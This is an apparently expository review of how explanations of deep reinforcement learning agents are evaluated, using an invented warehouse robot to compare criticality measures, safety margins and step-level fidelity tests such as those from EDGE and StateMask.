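# Evaluating explanations of deep reinforcement learning agents in critical states

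## What is there to explain in a deep reinforcement learning agent, and what could "good" mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical score for the result. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions. These networks have learned to play Atari games, Go and StarCraft II, and engineers have applied them to robots, communication networks and finance. They have too many parameters for anyone to tell, by inspecting them, why the agent chose one action over another. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain these choices.

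A few of an agent's decisions determine the outcome, while most hardly affect it. To judge whether an explanation of those few decisions is good, we first need to know what there is to explain and what "good" could mean.

### A robot in a warehouse

A robot that carries parcels through a warehouse can serve as an example, with invented figures. At each step the robot is in some state (its position, its load, and the shelves and people around it) and takes one of three actions: left, straight or right. Its camera shows only part of the state, and this part is the observation. The robot also receives a reward at each step: it gains 12 points for a delivery, loses 10 for falling from a loading ledge, which ends the run, and gets 0 for an ordinary step. The policy is the rule the agent uses to turn what it observes into an action, and here it is a neural network.

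The return is the total reward the agent collects from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less: a reward that arrives k steps later counts γᵏ times its face value. With γ = 0.98, a delivery nine steps away contributes 12 × 0.98⁹, or about 10.0 points. The Q-value of an action is the return expected if the agent takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

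Q(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in state s with action a.

The E stands for the expected value, an average over whatever chance may bring. The robot's Q-values in three places are these:

| State | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 10.0 | 9.8 | 9.6 |
| Beside a ledge | 9.0 | 8.8 | −10.0 |
| At a narrow door | 8.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The robot goes left in all three states. In the corridor, the choice makes almost no difference, because going straight delays the delivery by only one step and going right by two. Beside the ledge, left and straight are almost equally good, but going right sends the robot over the edge and lowers the return by 19 points. At the door, only left leads through, and either of the other actions lowers the return by 10 points. A state is critical when the choice of action makes a large difference to the return. The ledge and the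 door are both critical, though different measures of criticality rank them in different orders.

In a real agent, Q-values are estimates. A deep Q-network, used in many of the Atari agents that researchers have tried to explain, takes in the state and outputs a Q-value for every action at once, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. Other agents don't compute Q-values. Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used training method, adjusts the action probabilities directly, so anyone who wants Q-values for such an agent has to estimate them separately.

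### Kinds of explanation

In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2025) sorts more than 250 papers by what they set out to explain, counting 176 on whole policies, 90 on single actions and 13 on particular sequences of steps. In the ledge example, the main kinds of explanation would look roughly as follows.

A saliency map marks the parts of the observation that, according to the method used, influenced the agent's action. One common method blurs a small patch of the camera image, runs the network again, records how much its output changes, and repeats this across the image. If the output changes most when the blur covers the rim of the ledge, the map highlights the rim, but it doesn't show how the network interpreted the rim.

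A counterfactual state is an altered version of the state in which the agent would act differently, for instance the same aisle with a crate on the left, where the robot would go straight. Programs that generate counterfactual states can produce ones that don't help explain the agent's choice. Saulières shows one for the video game Ms. Pac-Man in which the agent would switch from right to left, but Ms. Pac-Man herself is missing.

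A surrogate policy is a simpler, readable model that imitates the agent, most commonly a decision tree. The robot's tree might contain the rule "if the edge is less than a metre away on the right, go left", and a reader could follow the tree from top to bottom.

A forecast describes what the agent expects to happen after an action. In *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, Towers (2025) retrained Atari agents to output the expected reward for each of the next steps instead of a single total. For the robot, the forecast for "right" would show an immediate loss of 10 points, and the forecast for "left" would show a delivery about fourteen steps later. Related methods split the Q-value by type of reward, such as delivery and damage, or predict events instead of points.

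A step-level explanation identifies the moments in an episode that decided its outcome. If the agent crashed into a door frame, the explanation might be a coloured bar under the video that turns red just before the door. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes one way to find such moments, which is to train a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones wherever this barely changes the final reward. The steps where the network has to keep the agent's own action are the critical ones.

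Finally, some explanations are sentences, such as "The robot keeps left because the floor ends on the right." Some programs produce them by filling in templates, some learn from explanations that people wrote, and newer ones have a language model summarise a forecast. How well the sentence reads depends on the program that writes it, which may have little connection with the policy that controls the robot.

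Critical states play two roles in this list, and the two are easy to confuse. In the first, the explanation consists of identifying the critical states. Step-level explanations do this, as do some policy summaries. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, for example, uses Q-values to pick out important states and shows a person short clips around them. In the second, a critical state is where a decision needs explaining. The supervisor already knows that the ledge matters and wants to know why the robot turned left there.

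The two roles call for different evidence. One can test the claim that the door decided the run by changing the robot's actions at the door, because the claim is about consequences. Changing the action will not show whether the rim of the ledge made the robot turn left, because that claim is about what happened in the network. Even an entirely correct step-level explanation can leave most of the interpretation to the reader. Cheng and colleagues point out that people who receive a set of critical frames must work out what the frames imply about the agent's strategy, which is tiring and requires knowledge of the domain.

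### Fidelity, plausibility and usefulness

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how well an explanation matches what the agent computes or does. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, whether or not it is true of the agent. Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a person's measured performance on a task.

Fidelity measures how well an explanation matches the agent, and the agent may be wrong about the world. Towers describes the fourth game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. At move 79, AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at 70 percent. By move 141 its estimate was below 20 percent, and it lost. An explanation that reported the 70 percent estimate at move 79 would have had perfect fidelity but would have misled anyone who took it for an accurate assessment of the position.

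An explanation of what the robot does at the ledge can have some of the three virtues and lack others. Suppose the warehouse has yellow tape along its ledges, and the network has learned to steer away from the tape. The drop itself has no effect on its output. The robot stands beside a taped ledge and correctly goes left.

A saliency map that highlights the tape but not the drop has high fidelity. It may seem odd to a supervisor, since people keep away from ledges because of the drop, and it does not improve the decision at this ledge. But it is valuable to the developer because it predicts that the robot may drive off a ledge where the tape has worn away. The explanation "the robot keeps left because the floor ends on the right" is far more plausible, but it is false. If supervisors believe it, they have no reason to watch the robot more closely when a new ledge opens without tape.

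An explanation can be useful even when it is false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes an imaginary system that explains the answers of a text-processing program. It highlights random content words when the program's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the better-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the program reached its answer. In the warehouse, a similar display would mark the drop whenever there is tape and scatter marks over the ceiling whenever there is none. Supervisors would soon learn to stop the robot when marks appear on the ceiling, and fewer robots would fall, even though neither the drop nor the ceiling ever influenced the network.

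Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from their example that better performance by users is not evidence of fidelity. This seems right, but it doesn't settle which virtue should come first, and researchers disagree about that.

The three also need different kinds of measurement. Researchers can measure plausibility by asking people, or by comparing the highlights with those that people would have drawn. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes both practices. The result depends on whom they ask. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) treats plausibility as varying with the user's knowledge and bias. Measuring usefulness requires a task. If the task is to predict the agent's behaviour, the measure is simulatability, which is how well someone can predict that behaviour when given the explanation. If the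 task is to supervise the agent, the measure is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the agent's action when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

Fidelity is hard to test because nobody can observe the network's reasons directly and compare the explanation with them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that the test should not involve human judgement, because a person who could see whether the explanation matched the network would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore test fidelity indirectly, typically by disturbing the features or steps that an explanation identifies as critical and checking whether the agent's performance falls more than it does after other disturbances. These tests rest on their own assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, calls fidelity an open validation problem because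 different tests can lead to different conclusions.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, since any explanation simplifies and will fail on some input. They propose grading fidelity by degree, including within particular regions of the input. Grading by region is important for agents with a few critical states, because a surrogate policy that agrees with the robot on 99 steps out of 100 may have all its disagreements at the ledge.

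Common practice lags behind these distinctions. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found no consensus on how to measure explainability in reinforcement learning, and Saulières still lists the lack of a unified way to compare methods among the field's shortcomings. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, 55 include a user study and 55 compare their explanations with those of another method.

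### Why an agent is harder to judge than an image classifier

Many tests of explanations come from image classification, where a network sorts pictures into categories and each picture has a correct label. If the network labels a cat as a dog, there is clearly an error to explain, and a good explanation should help a person find it. The robot's steps have no such labels. In the corridor, going straight has a Q-value of 9.8 and going left has 10.0, but it would be strange to call going straight a mistake. These Q-values also hold only if the robot follows its current policy afterwards, so a better policy might rank the actions differently.

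The effects of an action are also delayed. Towers gives the example of a chess move that can be explained in three ways: it captures a rook, it removes a defender of the enemy king, and it prepares checkmate. All three can be true, but they concern effects on different time scales. Anyone scoring explanations against one correct answer would first have to choose a time scale. The robot's position at the narrow door may be the result of a turn several steps earlier, and whether the explanation should name the door or the turn depends on what the person wants to do about it.

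The third difficulty is that the policy shapes which states occur, which has no real counterpart among classifiers because a classifier's answer does not change which picture comes next. A robot that keeps well to the left rarely comes close to the rim, so its logs contain thousands of corridor steps and few ledge steps, and an average over the logs mostly reflects the corridor. Forcing the robot to the rim for a test creates the missing states, but the network may have had little training on them. Cheng and colleagues see a related weakness in methods that learn from recorded episodes which steps are important, because the fidelity of these methods depends on the quality of the recordings and they are limited in what they can establish about states the recordings lack.

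### Who needs the explanation

What makes an explanation good also depends on its audience. Towers uses a list of five audiences, from data scientists to consumers, and notes that researchers often don't specify which one they have in mind. For agents in critical states, four audiences seem to matter most.

A developer who wants to find and repair a fault needs a faithful, detailed explanation and can tolerate an ugly one. The map that highlights the tape is the right one for this purpose because it points to a remedy, which is to train the robot in aisles without tape. Cheng and colleagues suggest that developers would gain most from methods that reveal the network's internal representations, provided they use the results in retraining.

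An operator supervises the agent at work and can overrule it. At the ledge, the operator has little time to decide whether to press the stop button, so an explanation that takes a minute to read comes too late, even if it describes the network completely and accurately. Usefulness is therefore the natural standard for an operator, but a display that works only because of a lucky correlation, like the marks on the ceiling, may stop working when that correlation no longer holds.

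An affected person, such as a packer who works below the ledge, neither built the robot nor controls it. The packer needs a short, plain-language account of what the robot will do nearby and when it might fail. The account must also be accurate, because the packer usually cannot check it.

After an accident, an investigator asks which step determined the outcome, whether a better action was still available at that step, and what in the observation led the network to choose as it did. A plausible explanation can mislead the investigator if it is unfaithful to the network's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case there, because it has legal consequences.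 An investigator who reads that the robot "kept away from the drop" on every earlier run could make the same mistake and look for a broken sensor when the cause was a missing strip of tape.

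## Which states are critical, and how is that measured?

The warehouse robot can lose more points at the ledge than at the narrow door, but a random action is more likely to be a mistake at the door, where only one action is safe. Which place is more critical depends on whether we measure how many points a mistake can lose or how likely a random action is to be a mistake. Researchers have chosen different measures, and when an explanation consists of critical states, the measure determines which states a person sees.

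### Measures that use the network's outputs

The simplest measure is the difference between the best and the worst Q-value in a state:

max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a.

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, used this measure for a trained agent that taught a beginner to play Pac-Man but could give advice only a fixed number of times. The teacher saved its advice for states where the difference exceeded a threshold. Torrey and Taylor credit the formula to Clouse, who had used it to estimate a learner's confidence. They computed it from the fully trained teacher's Q-values, which they considered a better guide to a state's importance. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe the measure as a way to sort states into critical and non-critical before comparing what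 the network's neurons do in each group.

For agents that output action probabilities instead of Q-values, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, take the same kind of difference between probabilities:

max π(a | s) − min π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. They wanted to know when an attacker should tamper with an agent's camera image. In five Atari games, attacks timed by this measure lowered the score as much as attacks at every step did, with about a quarter as many attacks. If the agent outputs Q-values, Lin and colleagues first turn them into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/T). The constant T is the temperature. At a low temperature nearly all the probability goes to the best action, and at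 a high one the actions become almost equally likely.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if acting randomly in it gives a much worse result than acting optimally. Their formula is the best Q-value minus the average Q-value:

max Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ Q(s, a),

where |A| is the number of actions. They also propose a version for action probabilities, which uses the entropy of the policy, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s). Entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action in a state and highest if all actions are equally likely. Huang and colleagues treat a state as critical when its entropy is below a threshold.

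Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, define a state's importance as the amount by which knowing the agent's action reduces the variance of its return. This equals the variance of the Q-values across actions, so it can be calculated without modelling the full distribution of returns. They give every action equal weight and label the top 10 percent of states as critical. In a maze where a column of cliffs has a single gap, the variance was highest in the gap. In Breakout, it was high when the ball was about to reach the paddle, except in a frame where the paddle would hit the ball whatever the agent did. The 10 percent threshold is a convention, though, and will label some states as critical even in a task that has no critical states.

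These measures give the following values for the robot. The last three rows use softmax probabilities, and entropy is calculated with natural logarithms. The figures are illustrative because the Q-values are invented.

| Measure | Open corridor | Beside the ledge | At the narrow door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst Q-value | 0.4 | 19.0 | 10.0 |
| Best minus average Q-value | 0.2 | 6.4 | 6.67 |
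| Best minus second-best Q-value | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| Variance of Q-values | 0.03 | 79.4 | 22.2 |
| Gap in probabilities, T = 1 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Gap in probabilities, T = 10 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Entropy, T = 1 (low means critical) | 1.09 | 0.69 | 0.001 |

### Why the rankings differ

A single bad action can make the difference between the best and worst action values large, even if every other action is safe. This measure suits a supervisor who fears a rare catastrophe, but it can make almost every state look critical. For example, a car on an empty, straight road nearly always has a wall or ditch beside it that it could hit with one sharp turn.

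Best minus average depends on how many actions are bad, so it is slightly higher at the door than at the ledge. But a fatal action may barely raise it when there are many harmless ones. If the robot could choose among 20 steering angles at the ledge and only one led over the edge, the difference would shrink to about one point, although the fall would be just as bad.

The difference in value between the best and second-best actions shows whether the agent has an alternative that is nearly as good. It is 0.2 at both the ledge and the corridor, because going straight is almost as good as going left in both. The measure therefore doesn't warn of the danger at the ledge, but it does identify states where only one action is acceptable.

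Variance gives extra weight to extreme values because it squares their distance from the average. It can therefore rank states differently from the average loss caused by a random action. In *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024) give an example with 21 actions. In one state, the agent's choice earns 100 points and each of the other 20 actions loses 100, so any other action leaves the agent 200 points worse off. In another state, the rewards are spread evenly from −100 to 100, and a random action leaves the agent 100 points worse off on average. The variance is about 1,814 in the first state and about 3,667 in the second, even though mistakes lose more points in the first.

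The gap in probabilities depends on the temperature. At T = 1 the door ranks above the ledge, because at the ledge the top action gets 55 percent of the probability and going straight gets 45. At T = 10 the order reverses. Only the temperature differs between these two rows of the table, so a ranking based on softmax probabilities means little without knowing the temperature.

### True criticality

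All of these values come from the network's own outputs, which may be wrong. To have something to check them against, Grushin and colleagues define true criticality, the expected loss of return when random actions replace the agent's next n actions:

c(t, n) = E[return under the policy from step t] − E[return after n random actions from step t, then the policy].

Each random action is drawn with equal probability from all the available ones, including the action the agent would have taken. At the ledge, the robot's own action is worth 9.0 and a random action is worth 2.6 on average, so the true criticality for n = 1 is 6.4. At the door it is 6.67. These values equal best minus average, as they do whenever the agent takes the best action and its Q-values are accurate. Unlike best minus average, true criticality allows n to be larger than one, and the loss is measured by running the environment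 instead of using the network's estimates. The loss is also in units of reward, so a developer can compare it with something familiar, such as the value of a delivery.

Nobody can try every sequence of random actions. With three actions and 16 steps there are already about 43 million. Grushin and colleagues instead estimate the loss by repeated simulation:

1. Run the agent up to step t and save the state of the simulator.
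2. Let the agent continue under its own policy for a fixed number of steps and record the return.
3. Go back to the saved state, take n random actions, hand control back to the policy, and record the return over the same period.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and subtract the average from the return recorded in the second.

The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99 and simulations of 459 steps, beyond which rewards are discounted to less than 1 percent of their original value. Each estimate used at least ten trials, which continued until there was 95 percent confidence that the estimate was within 0.2 of the true value.

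The method needs an environment that can be returned to an earlier state. If the simulator cannot save its state but is deterministic, the episode can be replayed from the start, which takes longer. If the environment is stochastic, the undisturbed run must also be repeated. None of this is possible with a real robot beside a ledge, so the estimates would have to come from a simulated warehouse. Grushin and colleagues leave open how well those estimates would apply to the real one.

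### Proxy criticality and safety margins

The simulations are far too slow to guide an agent while it operates. Collecting the data for two games and two agents took roughly a week on a desktop computer with one graphics card. During operation, Grushin and colleagues therefore use a proxy criticality, adapted from Lin and colleagues, that can be computed immediately from the network's outputs. One of their agents was trained with APE-X and outputs Q-values, so its proxy is the highest Q-value minus the lowest. The other was trained with A3C and outputs action probabilities, so its proxy is the gap between the largest and smallest logarithms of those probabilities. With softmax probabilities at T = 1, the robot's gap in logarithms is 19 at the ledge and 10 at the door, so using logarithms makes the ledge rank as more critical again.

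To find out how proxy values relate to true criticality, they ran 1,000 episodes for each agent in each game. They picked one step from each episode and estimated its true criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They chose half of the steps at random and the other half to cover the range of proxy values evenly, because most steps in these games have a low proxy value and a random selection would contain few critical ones. Then they smoothed the results into a map that shows how true criticality is distributed at each proxy value, and used it to find the 95th percentile of true criticality for each value.

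The last step converts this level into a safety margin, which is the number of random actions the agent can take before the expected loss exceeds a set tolerance. Suppose that 1, 2, 4 and 8 random actions in the corridor lead to expected losses of 0.2, 0.5, 1.5 and 5 points (illustrative figures), and that the tolerance is 2 points. The safety margin is then at least 4, and without simulations of five, six or seven random actions, the estimate stays at 4. At the ledge, a single random action leads to an expected loss of 6.4 points, so the margin is 0. An operator probably understands "four random moves to spare" more easily than a gap of 0.4 between Q-values. The computer only has to look up the margin in a table, using the current proxy value and the chosen tolerance.

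Every smaller number of random actions must also stay within the tolerance, because more random actions do not always do more damage. In Pong, the APE-X agent sometimes lost a second point after the random actions had ended. In some cases this second loss was more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

### The results in Pong and Beamrider

Grushin and colleagues built the maps from about four fifths of the data and tested whether the 95 percent level held for the remaining moments. The true criticality stayed below the level in 93 to 100 percent of cases across both games, both agents and all six numbers of random actions. They roughly estimated that a sample this small allows an error of 8 to 10 percentage points, so the 95 percent is not a strict guarantee.

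The relation between proxy and true criticality was much noisier than this result might suggest. In Pong, the A3C agent averaged between 20 and 21 points out of a maximum of 21, yet true criticality did not rise steadily with the proxy. The network seemed to underestimate the importance of a range of situations with middling proxy values. Evidently, an agent can play almost perfectly even when its proxy values are a poor guide to which states matter.

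A false negative is a state with a low proxy value and a high true criticality. Grushin and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations, covered in the next section, tended to miss such states because they disturbed the agent only at the steps with the highest proxy values. The safety margin gives some protection against false negatives. If low proxy values sometimes go with large losses, the 95 percent level rises and the margin shrinks. But too many false negatives make the margin so small that safe situations look dangerous.

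False positives hardly affect the margin. In Beamrider, many moments with the highest proxy values had a true criticality of about zero for up to four random actions. The authors consider this a minor problem because high proxy values are rare in ordinary play. But an operator who responds to high values would look mostly at these rare moments, and could spend a lot of time on ones that weren't critical.

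The most practical test used Beamrider, in which the player pilots a ship and shoots at enemy ships. Both agents played at an intermediate level and regularly lost their ship. The researchers recorded the safety margins over 100 episodes. With a tolerance of 1.0, the A3C agent's margin averaged 9.2 random actions over the whole game and 2.5 one step before the agent lost its ship. For the APE-X agent, the averages were 4.7 and 2.0. There is no such test for Pong, because the agents rarely lost a point.

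Just before the agent lost its ship, its proxy value was among the top 5 percent in 47 percent of cases for A3C and 22 percent for APE-X. We would expect about 5 percent if the proxy were unrelated to losses, so both proxies are clearly related to them. The agents differ in both their training and their proxies, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference made the A3C figure higher.

In the abstract, Grushin and colleagues attribute the 47 percent to the lowest 5 percent of safety margins, whereas the experiment counted the highest proxy values. They also suggest that supervising 5 percent of decisions could prevent roughly half of the agent's errors. However, nobody intervened in the experiment, and one step before destruction may be too late to save the ship. The paper also doesn't report how many high values were not followed by a loss. As an illustration, flagging 5 percent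 of the steps in a 2,000-step episode would produce 100 alerts. Grushin and colleagues leave a study with human operators to future work, so their results don't show whether safety margins help people.

### When the agent prefers the fatal action

True criticality compares the agent's own behaviour with random behaviour, so it can miss critical states when the agent behaves badly. Suppose the robot wrongly prefers to go right at the ledge. Its own action is now worth −10.0, while a random action is still worth 2.6 on average, so the one-step true criticality is −10.0 − 2.6 = −12.6. The result is negative because a random action would be better on average than the robot's own, and the worst error in the warehouse is therefore not identified as critical. The exact safety margin fails in the same way. The expected loss from a random action is negative and so within any tolerance, which gives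 a margin of at least one random action even though the robot is about to go over the edge.

Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but argue that the proxy usually stays high. They argue that an agent chooses a disastrous action because that action was beneficial in similar situations during training. If the choice of action mattered a great deal in those situations, the network's outputs will still differ strongly between actions, even though the wrong action now ranks highest.

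This is convincing for some errors but not for others. If the robot mistakes the aisle for its mirror image, with the drop on the left, its network might output −10.0 for left, 8.8 for straight and 9.0 for right (all outputs here are illustrative). Best minus worst is still 19, so the alarm goes off despite the error. But if the network fails to detect the ledge, it might output 9.6, 9.8 and 10.0, as it would in an open corridor. The difference is then only 0.4, so no alarm goes off, and the robot turns right and falls. The Beamrider results are consistent with a mixture of the two kinds of error. Proxy values tended to rise before a loss, but 53 percent of the A3C agent's losses and 78 percent of the APE-X agent's happened without a value in the top 5 percent.

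The same concern is part of the reason for using random actions. In *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023) explain that they chose random actions over the ones the agent rates worst because the agent's ratings may be wrong. A robot with its directions reversed would rate "left" as the worst action when it was actually the safe one, so a test that relied on this rating would steer the robot to safety.

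Criticality can also be measured against an optimal policy, which takes the best possible action at every step. Going left is worth 9.0 at the ledge, so the one-step criticality is 9.0 − 2.6 = 6.4, whichever action the robot prefers. Criticality then becomes a property of the environment. Spielberg and Azaria (2018), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, had already described it as proportional to the variance of the Q-values under the optimal policy. This approach requires an optimal or near-optimal policy, which would presumably be installed in the robot if it were available. Grushin and colleagues reject the option because finding such a policy can itself be intractable.

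A fix that takes less computation would be to simulate each available action for a single step, let the robot's own policy continue from there, and compare the best result with the average. This would also give 6.4 at the ledge, provided the robot drives safely after going left. If it would turn right at the next opportunity anyway, every first action ends in a fall, so the simulated values are all low and the state again appears not to be critical.

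### Critical for whom?

There are also good reasons to make criticality depend on the agent. Spielberg and Azaria (2022), in *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning*, left the optimal policy out of their later definition so that people, who often don't know that policy, could estimate criticality. They also observe that a chance to shoot from a distance is less critical for a novice basketball player than for a professional, because the novice will probably miss anyway. Similarly, a robot that always gets stuck in the narrow door loses little there by going straight.

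They suggest a policy-dependent version that weights each action by the probability that the agent will take it and then computes the variance. It is motivated by the car on the straight road, where most actions are harmless, so the ordinary variance may be low even though a sudden turn would put the car into a wall. But for a competent driver, who almost never makes that turn, the weighting seems to lower the variance further. The same happens with the robot, whose weighted variance, using softmax probabilities at T = 1, is about 0.03 in the corridor and 0.01 at both the ledge and the door. The two dangerous places are rated less critical than the corridor because the robot has learned to handle them.

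Some recent work on training language-model agents for multi-turn tasks uses definitions with the same property. *Drowning in Routine* (2026) calls a state routine if every action the policy might take leads to the same distribution of returns, and critical otherwise. *Critical-State RL* (2026) requires, among other conditions, that a critical state's best Q-value exceed the average under a reference policy by some minimum, and that the Q-values of the actions the current policy might take are not all equal. Under either definition, the ledge is not critical for a robot that always goes left or for one that always goes right. This makes sense for training, because an agent that always takes the same action in a state cannot learn from experience which action is better there. But a supervisor who used either definition to decide when to watch the robot would miss a fall that was certain to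 happen.

### Entropy and overconfident networks

Measures that use action probabilities also depend on how the agent learned those probabilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimizes only the return, and always going left in the corridor earns slightly more than sometimes going straight. After long training, the robot may choose left with a probability of 0.99 in the corridor as well as at the door. In both places, the gap in probabilities is then close to 1 and the entropy is close to 0. Huang and colleagues warn that such policies are essentially deterministic and that all states then count as critical.

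They therefore trained their agents with entropy regularisation. At every step the agent receives its normal reward plus a bonus, which is the entropy of its policy in that state multiplied by a constant, α. Acting randomly in the corridor loses the robot at most 0.4 points, so the bonus can outweigh the loss. At the door a random action loses 6.67 points on average, so with a modest bonus the robot keeps going left. After this training, low entropy is a meaningful sign that the choice of action matters.

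Even so, Huang and colleagues found Q-values more reliable than entropy, because a policy can earn the entropy bonus without really varying its behaviour. One example they mention is action clipping, where the simulator reduces excessive commands to a permitted maximum. A robot's policy could have high entropy because it spreads probability over many excessive steering commands, even though they all produce the same turn.

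Karino and colleagues switched the entropy bonus off when they tested their variance measure on Walker2d, a simulated walking figure. The measure still picked out plausible moments, such as when the figure must push off the ground with one leg while swinging the other forward. The variance of Q-values doesn't require the policy to act randomly, but it does require accurate Q-values for actions the agent rarely takes. A robot that stopped turning right at the ledge early in its training has little recent experience of what happens when it turns right there. Its Q-value of −10.0 for that action could drift without affecting its everyday performance, and both the variance and best minus worst would drift with it.

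Some newer methods do the opposite and treat high uncertainty as the sign of a critical state. *CARL* (2025), a training method for language-model agents, uses high entropy, on the grounds that several actions look plausible in such states and it is hard to tell which is best. Its measurements show higher entropy in highly critical states. *DiVeR* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots controlled by models that combine vision, language and action. It samples several candidate actions and measures how far apart they are in the network's internal representation. The candidates tend to lie close together while the arm moves through free space and spread out before a grasp. This spread correlates with a criticality measure based on simulated runs.

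The two rules can both be right because they apply to different agents. An agent with an entropy bonus acts randomly where it has learned that the choice doesn't matter, so high entropy indicates indifference. In the agents that *CARL* and *DiVeR* study, high entropy seems more often to indicate that the agent hasn't settled on one of several actions with different consequences. Anyone who uses entropy to select critical states needs to check which is true of their agent, preferably by simulating the consequences of different actions in a sample of states, because the wrong rule would lead them to explain the least important states.

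### Small errors

Most of these measures count actions that a working robot would hardly ever take. A robot arm that is reaching for a hammer won't suddenly swing backwards, but it may be slightly out of position. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, propose a measure called SCRIM for robots that learn by copying recorded demonstrations. It gives the worst effect that a small error can have:

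C(s) = max F(s, a + δ) − F(s, a), over all errors δ within a set limit.

Here a is the demonstrated action, and F is a learned estimate that increases as failure becomes more likely. To find the worst error, a second network adds small disturbances to the robot's actions and is trained with a reward for making the robot fail. In the hammer task, the disturbances were limited to 0.20 in each direction on a scale from −1 to 1. The second network keeps disturbing the robot at later steps, so F reflects the risk of failure under constant small disturbances, not after a single error.

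In a demonstration of the hammer task, SCRIM was highest just before contact, while the gripper was lining up with the handle and a small error could spoil the grasp. The variance measure from Karino and colleagues and the best-minus-average measure from Huang and colleagues both missed this phase and peaked during contact. Ciftci and colleagues explain that these two measures respond to differences between arbitrary actions and need accurate Q-values for all of them, while SCRIM needs accurate estimates only for actions close to the robot's own.

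The comparison shows one demonstration, and the researchers themselves judged the alignment phase to be critical. Better evidence comes from training. They report that robots succeeded more often when training gave extra weight to states with high SCRIM scores, and that the improvement was larger than with the other criticality measures. SCRIM would still miss the danger at the ledge if a fall required a full right turn and the limit allowed only a few degrees of error. The limit has to reflect the mistakes the robot might actually make, so someone has to know those mistakes in advance.

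## How do researchers test whether a method found the steps that decided the outcome?

Researchers test a step-level explanation by changing the agent's actions at the steps the explanation marks and checking whether the episode ends differently. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard test of this kind, and later papers use it or a close variant.

### The test and its score

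Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, carry out the test on each recorded episode as follows:

1. The explanation method gives every step an importance score, and the researchers keep the highest-scoring steps, for example the top 10 percent.
2. They find the longest unbroken stretch among these steps.
3. They replay the original actions up to the start of the stretch.
4. They replace the agent's actions with random ones for the length of the stretch.
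5. They let the agent finish the episode and record how much the reward has changed.

A long stretch of random actions tends to do more damage than a short one wherever it falls, so the fidelity score corrects for length:

fidelity = log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / L),

where d is the change in reward, d_max is the largest possible change, l is the length of the stretch and L is the length of the episode. A higher score is better. In *EDGE* the sign is the other way round, so the numbers in the two papers are not directly comparable.

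Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot's run lasts 100 steps. Ignoring the discount, the reward can change by at most 22 points, from +12 for a delivery to −10 for a fall. One method picks five steps beside the ledge, and random actions there change the reward by 11 points on average. With natural logarithms, its score is log(11/22) − log(5/100) = −0.69 + 3.00, or about 2.30. Another method picks a stretch of 20 steps, where random actions change the reward by 16.5 points on average. Its score is only 1.32, because the stretch is four times as long. A score of zero would mean that the share of the reward at stake equals the share of the episode randomised.

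The correction can score short stretches too highly. If a method's top steps are scattered across the episode, the longest unbroken stretch may be a single step. One step that changes the reward by 2.2 points scores 2.30, the same as the five steps that change it by 11. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, avoid this by sliding a window of fixed width along the episode and testing the position with the highest average importance. Both versions test only one place, so if the ledge and the door both decided the run, one of them goes untested.

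Because the score uses the absolute value, a change in either direction raises it. The ledge therefore scores high even for the robot that wrongly prefers to turn right there, although its true criticality is negative. The drawback is that random variation can also raise the score. If people walk through the warehouse at random, two runs will differ somewhat even when the robot acts the same way, and absolute differences don't cancel out when averaged over episodes. True criticality averages many simulated runs from the same state, so it could serve as a less noisy ground truth.

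Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *AIRS*, use a different score, which compares the selected steps with randomly chosen ones:

RRD = |R_select − R_origin| / |R_random − R_origin|.

The relative reward difference (RRD) uses three rewards: R_origin from the original episode, R_select after random actions at the steps the explanation selected, and R_random after random actions at randomly picked steps. It divides the change from R_origin to R_select by the change from R_origin to R_random. If these changes are 11 and 4 points, the RRD is 2.75. An RRD of 1 means that the explanation did no better than chance, which makes it easier to interpret than a fidelity score of 2.30.

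### Methods that learn from recordings

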